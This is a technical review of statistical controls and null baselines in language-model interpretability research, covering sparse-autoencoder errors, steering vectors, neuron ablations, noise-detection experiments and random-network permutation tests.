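In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. Reconstructions are never exact, so Gurnee also tried random points equally far from the original activations. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the autoencoder's errors pathological because they seemed to lie in the most harmful directions.

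Gurnee found that the whole distribution of KL divergences had shifted upwards, so the result didn't come from a few extreme tokens. Gurnee also tested whether SAE errors might reinforce one another across tokens while independent random errors didn't. When only one token per text was changed, the SAE reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random error at that token.

The random points were isotropic. In April 2024, Jack Lindsey described a related experiment on a four-layer transformer in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and wrote that isotropic perturbations are arguably "a weak baseline". Activations probably vary much more in some dimensions than in others, and an autoencoder trained to reconstruct them will concentrate on the dimensions that vary. Lindsey also tried a stronger baseline and still tentatively concluded that SAE latents have an unusually strong influence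 on the output.

Heimersheim and Mendel generated random artificial activations with the mean and covariance of real ones. The network's output was far less sensitive to isotropic random directions than to directions towards these activations, so they left isotropic directions out of their main comparisons. They compared pushes towards a real activation with pushes towards an artificial one. The output began to change after a shorter push towards the real activation, which they took as evidence that the network is especially sensitive to its own features.

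Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel had defined a direction as target minus starting point, $z - x$, so a push along it removes the original activation while adding the new one. If the two activations are equally long and at right angles, removing $x$ accounts for half of the push's squared length. A push along a latent that isn't active on the text removes nothing comparable. Lindsey's results had already suggested that removal is disruptive, because deleting a latent did much more damage than doubling it, although both move the activation equally far.

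Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiments on GPT-2 small with mixtures, which don't contain $x$. At layer 6, both kinds of mixture changed the output less than the corresponding differences, but covariance-matched mixtures still changed it more than isotropic directions did. Real and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect, so most of the advantage that Heimersheim and Mendel found for real activations disappeared. Subtracting $x$ can't fully explain that advantage, because Heimersheim and Mendel subtracted it to form both directions they compared. The subtraction would have to matter more for one direction than for the other, and Lee and Heimersheim don't show why it should. Heimersheim and Mendel nevertheless added a note to their report saying that the new baselines may largely explain the difference.

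The excess damage from SAE reconstructions shrank too. At layer 6, reconstructions had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched mixtures of equal length, across autoencoders with very different numbers of active latents. At other layers, Lee and Heimersheim found that reconstructions sometimes did more damage than mixtures and sometimes less, and did not explain why. Some of the remaining excess may be real. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that autoencoders trained only to reconstruct activations tend to neglect features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output.

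A robust summary would not have prevented the original mistake, because the whole distribution had shifted and a median or a Hodges–Lehmann ratio would also have shown a large excess. More tokens would only have narrowed the interval around that excess. The measurements were sound, but the isotropic baseline made any realistic error look pathological.

Better baselines also weakened the case for SAE latents. All the latents that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic directions, but whether they had more effect than mixtures depended on the type of autoencoder and on how many latents it used at once. Latents from sparser autoencoders, which use fewer at once, had larger effects. Sparser autoencoders may find more important features, but Lee and Heimersheim note that these latents may simply point more towards the high-variance directions.

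### Feature-specific error correction

By 2026, researchers were asking whether a direction is more sensitive than blends of itself with other directions, rather than comparing it with random ones. The reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If that is true, the feature directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature faintly activates many others. Theory predicts that a network computing with such features must suppress this interference while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

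Interference spreads over many features, whereas a real signal is concentrated on one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore model the response to a perturbation $v$ as

$$R(v) = G\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^{\,p}\Big),$$

where each $f_i$ is a candidate feature direction, $w_i$ is its sensitivity and $G$ is some function of the total. The exponent $p$ measures how much the network favours concentrated perturbations over spread-out ones. To estimate it, they find the rotation angle at which the response passes their threshold for each of two directions and for blends of the two.

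Take two equally sensitive directions and an even blend of them. If one unit of perturbation along either direction reaches the threshold, the blend needs $r$ units, of which $r/\sqrt2$ lies along each. The threshold condition is $2(r/\sqrt2)^p = 1$, so

$$r = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

At $p = 2$ the blend needs one unit, and the network is no more sensitive to the pure directions than to the blend. At $p = 3$ the blend needs 12% more. As $p$ grows without limit, $r$ approaches 1.41, and the network responds only when one component is large enough by itself.

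Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six kinds of direction at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The table's last column converts each mean exponent into the extra perturbation an even blend would need.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra push for an even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents (most active) | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
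| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 1% |

MELBO searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The intervals come from resampling directions instead of pairs, because pairs that share a direction are not independent evidence.

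The isotropic and random-difference rows are nearly the same, although the choice between these two kinds of baseline decided the earlier dispute. The method divides each direction's response by that direction's sensitivity before fitting $p$, so a control that is weak overall doesn't automatically make the tested direction look special. This makes the result more convincing than another ratio to a random baseline would be. But the effect is small. Even for contrastive directions, the typical blend needs only about 6% more perturbation.

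The finding seems robust for contrastive directions. Mean exponents stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the model, layer, output measure, threshold or source of text. When they gradually turned the directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The evidence for SAE latents is more limited, because it comes from only the 33 most active latents in one dictionary.

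Earlier experiments in this line of research, from March 2026, had less favorable results for SAE latents. They compared complete response curves for contrastive directions, SAE latents and differences between random activations in three models. Contrastive directions, such as the one from English to Mandarin, changed later activations after much smaller rotations. SAE latents, including those most active on the prompt, mostly behaved like the random differences.

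Both results can be true because the March curves measure absolute sensitivity, which the exponent is designed to exclude. A latent may need as large a rotation as a random direction to reach the threshold, while a blend of two latents needs a rotation about 4% larger. A difference that small would be hard to see in curves that vary greatly between prompts. The two experiments also selected latents differently. Together they give some evidence that the network distinguishes SAE latents from their blends, but little evidence that it is unusually sensitive to the latents.

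An exponent above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that preliminary searches for directions with high exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Plateaus may also have a cause other than error correction. For example, the network might pull any unusual activation back towards the region where real activations lie.

### When the null saturates

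Matching the covariance fixed the problem in GPT-2, but it can fail badly where a few entries of the activation vector are enormous. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case from research on refusal and moral judgement. The researcher built a three-dimensional "moral subspace" from activations on moral texts, then tested whether a direction lies inside it. The score was the length of a unit direction's projection onto the subspace, from 0 (at right angles to it) to 1 (entirely inside). The null consisted of random directions with the covariance of real activations.

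In the open model OLMo-3, 95% of the random directions scored below 0.26, which left plenty of room for a meaningful direction to score higher. In Qwen2.5-7B, 95% scored below 0.92. A null distribution this close to the maximum score is saturated, because hardly any result could exceed it. A researcher might then conclude that a direction is unrelated to the subspace when the test could not have detected a connection.

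Massive activations caused the saturation. One entry held 59% of the variance in Qwen, compared with 32% for the largest entry in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson summarises the imbalance with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals 15 if the variance is spread evenly over 15 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. The values were 43 for OLMo-3, 1.5 for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. Since one entry held only 59% of Qwen's variance, a ratio of 1.0 implies that other large entries rise and fall with it. The random directions were therefore nearly all the same direction, up to sign. A perturbation study that drew its random pushes this way would in effect test one direction again and again.

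The main remedy is standardisation, which divides each entry by its standard deviation before computing the directions and the null. Suppose an activation has two entries, with standard deviations of 100 and 1. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998. After division they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. Reblitz-Richardson takes the standard deviations from texts with matching format and position, and leaves out the tokens that carry the massive activations. Standardisation raised the participation ratio to 39 in Qwen and 89 in Llama. The verdict for OLMo-3, which had no such problem, was the same with and without standardisation, as expected.

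Standardisation also removes differences in variance that may be meaningful. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson instead removed every entry that held more than 5% of the variance. On one question about refusal, the two remedies gave opposite results. The refusal direction scored 0.20 against 0.10 for the controls after standardisation, but 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55 after removal. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at another token or changing the prompt format, because no repair to the null can be trusted.

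Standardising works better for comparing directions than for perturbing activations. When a researcher draws a random direction in standardised units and converts it back before adding it to the activation, the conversion multiplies the massive entry by its huge standard deviation. If the researcher then scales all perturbations to the same length in the original units, most of that length goes into the massive entry. Researchers can avoid this by measuring length in standardised units or by leaving massive entries out of the random draws, provided they treat the tested direction the same way.

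Even an unsaturated null with the right covariance matches variance but not necessarily influence on the output. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, the highest-variance component of a set of moral directions transferred only 1% of the full effect on refusals and 5% of the effect on judgements. These estimates come from 23 pairs of prompts and have no uncertainty intervals, but they show why a covariance-matched direction can also be a weak baseline.

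### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the property is present, and it shows whether the measurement can detect that property. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a direction failed to beat the null because it is unimportant or because the test cannot detect its importance.

Reblitz-Richardson found an example of the latter in OLMo-3, at the last token before the model's answer. Moral directions left out when building the moral subspace served as positive controls, since they should lie largely inside it. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. If even known moral directions don't stand out from random ones, a low score for the refusal direction is not evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

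The null was high here because the activations vary along few directions at that point, with a participation ratio of 14.7. If variance were spread evenly over that many directions, a random direction among them would typically score about $\sqrt{3/14.7}$, or 0.45, on any three-dimensional subspace of them, which is as high as the positive controls scored. Massive activations weren't the cause, since the largest entry held only 0.2% of the variance at that token. Standardisation lowered the null only slightly, from 0.557 to 0.52. A low participation ratio doesn't always make the test uninformative, though. At a similarly narrow point in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the positive controls scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so it is safer to run the positive control than to rely on the ratio.

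Perturbation studies have more trouble finding positive controls, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Lee and Heimersheim said future work needs a better one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made one from a two-layer toy network whose features are known by construction. The network removes noise from its input and handles more features than it has neurons. Their method gave exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true features, about 2 for random directions, and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features. That last range is close to the value for contrastive directions in language models. The method can therefore detect error correction where it exists, and imperfect directions could explain the lower exponents in real models. But the toy network has random weights and an unusual activation function, so the match is weak evidence that language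 models work the same way.

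## Controls for steering, noise and ablated components

If adding a "refusal" vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse more often, the vector may represent refusal, but there are other possible explanations. Any vector of the same length might have the same effect. The vector might damage the model, and damaged models might refuse more. Averaging activations from the prompts used to build the vector might produce this effect however the prompts are labelled. If the refusals were all labelled A, the vector might only make the letter A more likely. Comparing the vector with random vectors of equal length tests only whether length explains the effect. Each of the other explanations needs its own control, as do the alternative explanations of ablation and noise results.

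### Three nulls for one steering vector

Raj made 28 steering vectors, one for each of seven behaviours in each of four chat models. Each vector is the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and activations on answers that show its opposite. Raj tested the vectors on questions with two possible answers and measured the gain as the change in the behaviour's share of the probability, counted as positive when it went the intended way. Raj had already chosen the layers and strengths using other data, which left 109 combinations of vector, sign and strength, called operating points. The average gain was 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), enough to move an answer from 50% to about 62%.

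At every operating point, Raj drew 20 directions from each of three nulls:

- Equal length: a random direction, scaled to the length of the real vector.
- Shuffled labels: the same calculation on the same texts, except that a coin toss decides for each pair which activation to subtract from which. The result is then scaled to the real vector's length.
- Equal off-target KL: a random direction, scaled until it changes the output on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours as much as the real vector does, to within 10%.

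| Null | Average gain | Points where the real vector beat the null's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84.4% |

Random directions have an average gain close to zero, however large their individual effects are. This is because a random direction is as likely to come up as its exact opposite, and if one raises the behaviour by 0.1, the other lowers it by about 0.1. Describing 0.124 against 0.001 as "124 times random" would therefore be a mistake. The last column is more informative because it depends on how widely the random gains vary, and it shows that the equal-length null was the easiest to beat.

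Shuffled labels were the hardest to beat, partly perhaps because shuffling doesn't fully remove the real vector. Write the difference for pair $i$ as $v + n_i$, where $v$ is what all pairs share and $n_i$ is particular to the pair. With random signs $\varepsilon_i$, the shuffled sum over $N$ pairs is

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i (v + n_i) = v\sum_i \varepsilon_i + \sum_i \varepsilon_i n_i.$$

Both terms typically grow with $\sqrt N$, so adding pairs doesn't make the first one negligible. If $v$ and the $n_i$ are equally long, the shuffled vector typically has a cosine of about 0.7 with $v$ or $-v$. If all pairs gave the same difference, nearly every shuffled vector would be the real one or its reverse, so the real one could never stand out. In Llama 3.1, the real vectors beat the shuffled null at only 53.1% of operating points. The texts may give a vector that moves the behaviour however they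 are labelled, or the pairs may merely give similar differences. Reporting the cosines between shuffled and real vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

Twenty directions are also too few to locate a 97.5th percentile, which falls between the two largest values, so Raj treats the percentages as descriptive, not as significance tests. The percentages are far above what chance would produce, though the 109 points come from 28 vectors and so are not independent successes. In Mistral, KL matching succeeded for only 82.0% of the random directions, and the unmatched ones may not be typical.

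Together the nulls make a good case that these vectors do more than push hard or disrupt the output.

### When a random push moves the outcome

The effects of random pushes may not cancel out when general disruption tends to lower the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B write stories while they steered it towards or away from social events (those that change the relations between characters). They took the steering vector from a classifier trained to predict, from the model's activations, whether the next event would be social. Another language model then marked the main events in each story, and the score was the percentage of those events that were social.

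Each condition and strength had 100 generated stories. The control was one random direction at right angles to the steering vector and of the same length. Strength is measured in units of the activations' normal variation along the steering vector. Steering along the random direction lowered the score by 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2) at strength 16 and by 7.8 points (2.7 to 12.9) at strength 32.

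| Strength | Compared with | Steering towards social events | Steering away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No steering | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| 16 | Random direction | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | No steering | +26.1 | −32.7 |
| 32 | Random direction | +33.9 | −24.9 |

Steering has an effect in both comparisons, but its apparent asymmetry depends on the baseline. Steering away from social events seems to work better when compared with unsteered stories, while steering towards them seems to work better when compared with the random direction. The random direction is the fairer baseline if any push of that length would cause the same general disruption. The unsteered stories are fairer if that particular direction happens to have an effect of its own. Testing a single random direction can't show which is the case, and Jung and colleagues call it a limited control.

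Comparing the two opposite pushes avoids the problem because any disruption common to both cancels. Their scores differ by 41.5 points at strength 16 and 58.8 at strength 32. The midpoint of the two scores gives another estimate of the disruption, at 3.6 points below the unsteered score at strength 16 and 3.3 below at strength 32. This is about half the estimate from the random direction, though the intervals are wide enough for the two estimates to be consistent.

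Steering in opposite directions was even more useful as a control in a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, which used 30 stories per condition. At strength 8, steering away from social events lowered the score by 13.9 points, but steering towards them also lowered it, by 11.7 points. Without the second result, the first would have looked like a success. Most of the steered stories had degenerated into broken or repetitive text, which contained no events and so scored zero. At strength 16, all of the stories degenerated in both directions.

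The random direction of equal length would not have exposed this, because it produced no degenerate stories in Gemma at any strength, so it is a weak baseline here too. To rule out disruption, a researcher needs either to steer in the opposite direction or to use a control matched by its effect on the output, as in Raj's KL null.

### Exchanging the answers

Many steering vectors are built from multiple-choice prompts. If the desired answer is always C, the average difference between activations may encode the letter as well as the meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using judgements of social behaviour. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for the ship's engineer. For each of four models, they built three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) from prompts in which A meant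 taboo, B normal and C expected. They kept these vectors fixed and changed which letter had which meaning.

Gao and colleagues measured the rise in the log-probability of the target answer relative to the source answer, then subtracted the same rise under random directions of equal length. They divided this difference by its standard deviation across questions to get the standardised effect, which averaged 4.94 with the original letters and −0.00 when they exchanged A and C. With the letters exchanged, the average stayed between −0.17 and 0.18 whichever of five random directions they subtracted.

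So the 4.94 alone is not evidence that the vectors steered the concept. The vectors still had a clear effect after the letters were exchanged. In unstandardised units, the letters that had belonged to the target answers gained 3.19 relative to those that had belonged to the source answers, while the target meanings gained only 0.02. With the original letters, the two measures are necessarily the same, and both were 4.63.

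Exchanging the letters gave zero effect rather than a negative one, which may seem odd. Suppose a vector acts only on letters, raising the old target letter by half a unit and lowering the old source letter by the same amount.

| Vector | Letters it moves | Target minus source after the exchange | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo to expected | C up, A down | A minus C | −1 |
| Taboo to normal | B up, A down | B minus C | +½ |
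| Normal to expected | C up, B down | A minus B | +½ |

The average is exactly zero, so an effect on letters alone would also give the observed result. If that were the explanation, we would expect positive effects for two of the three vectors in each model, or 8 of 12 in all. Gao and colleagues found 6 to 8.

The other four ways of assigning the letters suggest that the meaning still had some influence. If a vector gives separate pushes to the letters and the meaning, and the two add up, the results for all the reassignments fit pushes of roughly 3.6 for the letters and 1.0 for the meaning, so about a fifth of the original 4.63 would have come from the meaning. The fit is loose, because the estimate for the meaning ranges from about 0 to 2.2 depending on the assignment. But it agrees with the finding that replacing the letters with the words themselves gave a standardised effect of 5.49,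 and replacing them with invented codewords gave 4.71. These values show that the effect is consistent across questions, but it could still be smaller than with letters, because a small effect that hardly varies also has a high standardised value.

Whether the meaning or the old label moves more depends on the model and the task. Averaged over several sets of answer labels and display orders, the meaning moved by 2.20 and the old label by 1.55 in Qwen, but by 0.35 and 2.02 in Mistral. On another dataset of social judgements, the meaning moved more on average. A multiple-choice vector therefore has to be tested before anyone can say whether it controls letters.

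A comparison with random directions could not have revealed the problem, because the 4.94 already excludes their effect. Only a few dimensions of the activation (4 to 16, depending on the model) strongly affect which letter the model prefers. The part of the steering vectors in those dimensions made up 15.4% of their squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect on letters. Gao and colleagues also tried random vectors of the same length as that part, confined to the same dimensions. These changed the answer probabilities nearly as much overall, but shifted them towards the old target letter by only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the real part. General disruption of the answers therefore doesn't explain the result either.

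One remedy is to build a vector under each of the six assignments of letters and average them. This should cancel most of the letter effect, and the vectors did change as expected. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain with the answers written out as words rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

A steering vector can pass the exchange test without changing behaviour outside multiple choice. Gao and colleagues exchanged A and B when testing published vectors for hallucination and refusal in two Llama 2 models. The effects were 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before, so the letters can't explain them. But in free text, the refusal vector did not make the models refuse more (the change was −0.13 on a scale of 0 to 10, interval −0.54 to 0.18). Raj found much the same in four models, where steering towards refusal gave an average score of 2.51 out of 4, compared with 2.62 unsteered.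 The exchange results make it unlikely that letters explain Raj's multiple-choice gains, which used the same families of behaviour. The free-text results show that claims about refusal in conversation need to be tested there.

### Random sets of neurons

When ablating part of a network does harm, the usual rival explanation is that removing any other part of the same size would do as much. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) searched the 147,456 MLP neurons of the language model OpenCoder-1.5B for those that respond to particular Python constructs, such as `for` loops. For each construct, Wilam set the 7,373 neurons (5%) that responded most strongly to zero and measured the rise in loss at positions where the grammar dictates the next token. As a control, Wilam zeroed random sets of the same size.

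At the end of training, the selected neurons did more damage than the average of 200 random sets for 14 of 16 constructs. The median excess was 0.40 nats (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70), and the largest was 5.95 nats, for `try`.

Researchers often then divide the excess by the standard deviation across the random sets and report a result such as "eight standard deviations above random". Wilam declined to do this because a few random sets happen to include neurons that are critical to the model's performance, and the standard deviation keeps growing as more sets are drawn.

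Suppose removing the selected neurons raises a model's loss by 0.6 nats, while removing a random 5% of neurons usually raises it by about 0.1 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two particular neurons can stand in for each other, so removing both raises the loss by 10 nats. Only one random set in 400 contains both neurons. A sample of 20 sets has a 5% chance of including such a set, while a sample of 320 has a 55% chance.

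| Random sets | Standard deviation | Selected neurons above the random average |
|---|---|---|
| 20, none with both neurons | 0.05 | 10 standard deviations |
| 320, one with both neurons | 0.56 | 0.8 standard deviations |

The selected neurons are the same, and they still do more damage than 319 of the 320 random sets. A study with fewer controls would report the more impressive number. Counting how many random sets do at least as much damage avoids this problem, because each set counts only once, however extreme it is.

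Wilam also ran the experiment with 20 and with 320 random sets. The median excesses at three points in training were 0.08, 0.27 and 0.40 nats with 20 sets, close to the 0.06, 0.25 and 0.40 with 200, so 20 sets were enough to estimate the median over many constructs. They are too few for a claim about one construct, because a selection no better than random would still beat all 20 one time in 21. Testing 16 constructs at once at the 5% level requires a probability of at most 1 in 320 for the strongest result, which takes at least 319 random sets. With 320, the selected neurons beat every random set for 2 of the 16 constructs early in training and for 8 at the end. This is good evidence that selected neurons tend to matter more in general, but it supports the claim individually for only half of the constructs at the end of training.

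Matching sets of neurons by number does not match the size of the intervention, because zeroing strongly active neurons is a larger change. Wilam's selection partly guards against this by measuring each neuron's response relative to its usual variation at similar positions in the text. When Wilam ignored position, the selection included more neurons whose activations are usually large at those positions, and the median excess at the end of training rose from 0.40 to 0.73 nats. A stricter control would match the random sets on total activation as well as number.

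Comparison with random sets also can't show that the neurons are specific to their construct. The neurons selected for `for` loops tend to be selected for many other constructs too, so removing them might damage the model's handling of Python in general. Zeroing the neurons selected for a different construct would test this.

### Noise and the question asked

Random noise has no intended meaning, so alternative explanations of a result concern how the researcher measures the noise's effect. Fornasiere and colleagues showed eight language models two sentences, applied dropout or Gaussian noise to the activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. Once the noise was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. This could mean that the models recognise noise, but noise might instead make a model more likely to choose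 the perturbed sentence, whatever the question.

To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues kept the noise but asked a different question, such as which of two sentences was about dogs when the other was about Montréal. The perturbed sentence was the right answer half of the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Every model stayed above 95% over a range of noise strengths at which it could also locate the noise. For Qwen3-32B, this range was dropout rates from 0.18 to 0.54 and noise standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.22. Above the range, accuracy on the easy questions fell, which marks the start of general disruption. The researchers confined their later experiments to these ranges.

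The topic-question control rules out a strong bias towards choosing the perturbed sentence, but perhaps not a weak one. Suppose noise adds 2 to the logit of the perturbed sentence's letter, and knowing the topic adds 8 to the correct letter's logit. The model would then answer every topic question correctly, but it would also choose the perturbed sentence every time it was asked about noise, because nothing else favours either letter. A question with no right answer would be a more sensitive test.

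Fornasiere and colleagues used control questions in a related experiment, which showed models one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without noise, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise levels, most said yes at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for Gaussian noise. Noise might simply make models say yes to anything, so the controls asked whether the sentence was in French (no), whether it was in English (yes), and whether a coin tossed beforehand had landed on heads (unknowable). Models said yes at most 17.1% of the time when the right answer was no. Their answers to the unknowable questions mostly reflected each model's leaning towards yes or no. These results are better evidence against a simple bias than the topic questions provide, although they concern a different task.

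In a further experiment, the researchers asked models to name the perturbation. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B gave the right name more often as either kind of noise grew stronger. Dropout might favour one of the two words for reasons unrelated to its meaning, so the researchers repeated the test with 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". None of these pairs gave the same pattern, but "masking" and "jitter", near-synonyms of the right words, did.

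Noise size is harder to rule out as an explanation in this last experiment. Dropout noise, unlike Gaussian noise, grows with the component's output, so the sizes of the two vary differently across layers, and a model could tell them apart by that alone. Scaling the Gaussian noise to match the length of the dropout noise at each component would remove this difference.

### Which control answers which objection

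| Claim | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A vector steers a behaviour | Any push of that length would do it | Random directions of equal length |
| | The push disrupts the model | The opposite push; random directions with equal off-target KL |
| | Those texts give such a vector whatever the labels | Shuffled labels, with cosines to the real vector |
| | The vector favours an answer letter | The same vector with the letters reassigned |
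| | The effect exists only in multiple choice | Free text, scored without knowledge of the condition |
| A set of neurons carries a function | Removing that many neurons always does harm | Many random sets of equal size, compared by rank |
| | The selected neurons are simply more active | Random sets with equal total activation |
| | The neurons serve many functions | Neurons selected for a different function |
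| A model can locate noise | Noise draws it to the perturbed sentence | The same noise with an unrelated question, or one with no right answer |
| A model can report noise | Noise makes it say yes | Questions whose answer is no or unknowable |
| A model can name the kind of noise | Noise favours one label | Unrelated pairs of labels |
| | The kinds of noise differ in size | Noise of equal length at each component |

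## Untrained networks and shuffled labels as null models

The controls described so far replace one part of an experiment, such as the direction of a perturbation or the set of neurons removed. For a stronger test, researchers repeat the whole method, including any training and selection, on a network with random weights or on data with shuffled labels, to check whether it produces a finding where there is none. If it does, the original finding could have arisen in the same way.

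### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

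*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model. The researchers gave the model random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They then tested every layer and principal component for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, as we would expect from so many tests, and the researchers note that a standard correction should remove them. But a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

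The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't necessarily a fluke. Random layers still turn "excellent" and "awful" into different vectors, so the activations really do contain information about sentiment. The mistake would be to conclude that the network has learned to work out sentiment. The researchers distinguish four types of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the seed or an uncorrected number of tests.
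- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the measured quantity isn't the one the claim is about.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and mismatch. Perturbation studies can have a mismatch too, for instance if a component looks important only because ablating it moves the activations far.

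### The permutation p-value

The proposed remedy is to run the method on $B$ random networks and count how many score at least as high as the real one. If $T$ is the real network's score and $T_b$ the score of random network $b$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

Adding 1 counts the real network as one more draw, so a network that beats all $B$ random ones has $p = 1/(B+1)$, just as a latent that beats 20 random pushes ranks first of 21. Without the 1, a network that beat the only random network it was compared with would have $p = 0$.

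| Random networks | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.003 |

The same minimum p-value applies to random directions, random sets of neurons and shuffled labels. A result a thousand times larger than any of its five controls still has $p = 0.17$. The gap is informative, but getting a smaller p-value from it requires assuming a shape for the null distribution, and five values are too few to support that assumption.

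The researchers applied the test to the real BERT, using 100 random versions of it. Sentiment probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on the random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes significantly beat those on the random networks only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and remains after a pass through random layers. Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the trained layers contribute.

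A perturbation study might compute its score by dividing the damage from removing selected neurons by the damage from removing random ones. The researcher would then have to repeat the selection in each random network, because selection alone could produce the result. At least one finding about perturbations has held up in a comparison with random networks, which lack the stable regions that Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found in trained ones.

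### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The best-known results from random networks concern sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Another language model described each latent from texts that activated it, and was scored on how well it could use the description to pick out the tokens on which the latent was active. The random networks scored about as high as the trained one at the largest model size, but lower at the smallest.

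The autoencoders still found different things in random and trained networks. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. The description score doesn't capture that difference, but a simple count of how many different tokens activate a latent does.

Some measures are meaningless for a random network. Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered is one of them, because the network predicts text badly whether it receives its own activations or the autoencoder's reconstruction.

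Other researchers keep the language model trained and randomise part of the autoencoder, so their baselines test something different. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. They also tried a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

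| Baseline | Left intact | What a better score for the trained version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Network before training | Architecture and text | Training matters, perhaps only by changing the size of the weights |
| Weights redrawn with their trained mean and variance | Also the size of the weights | The learned arrangement of the weights matters |
| The same, with trained embeddings | Also the learned token vectors | The layers after the embedding matter |
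| Trained network, new random vector for every token | The learned layers | The score depends on which tokens the text contains |
| Untrained dictionary | The trained network | Training the dictionary matters |
| Frozen encoder | The network and the learned directions | Learning when each latent is active matters |
| Frozen decoder | The network and the learned encoder | Learning the directions matters |
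| Soft-frozen decoder | The same, and part of what the directions learn | Letting the directions move further matters |

The first four baselines are from Heap's team. The fourth scored near chance, which shows that the description score at least drops when no stable link remains between tokens and vectors.

Korznikov's team measured causal editing. An edit might copy some of the latents for "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The results below are for one common type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, over three seeds.

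| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Causal editing (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |

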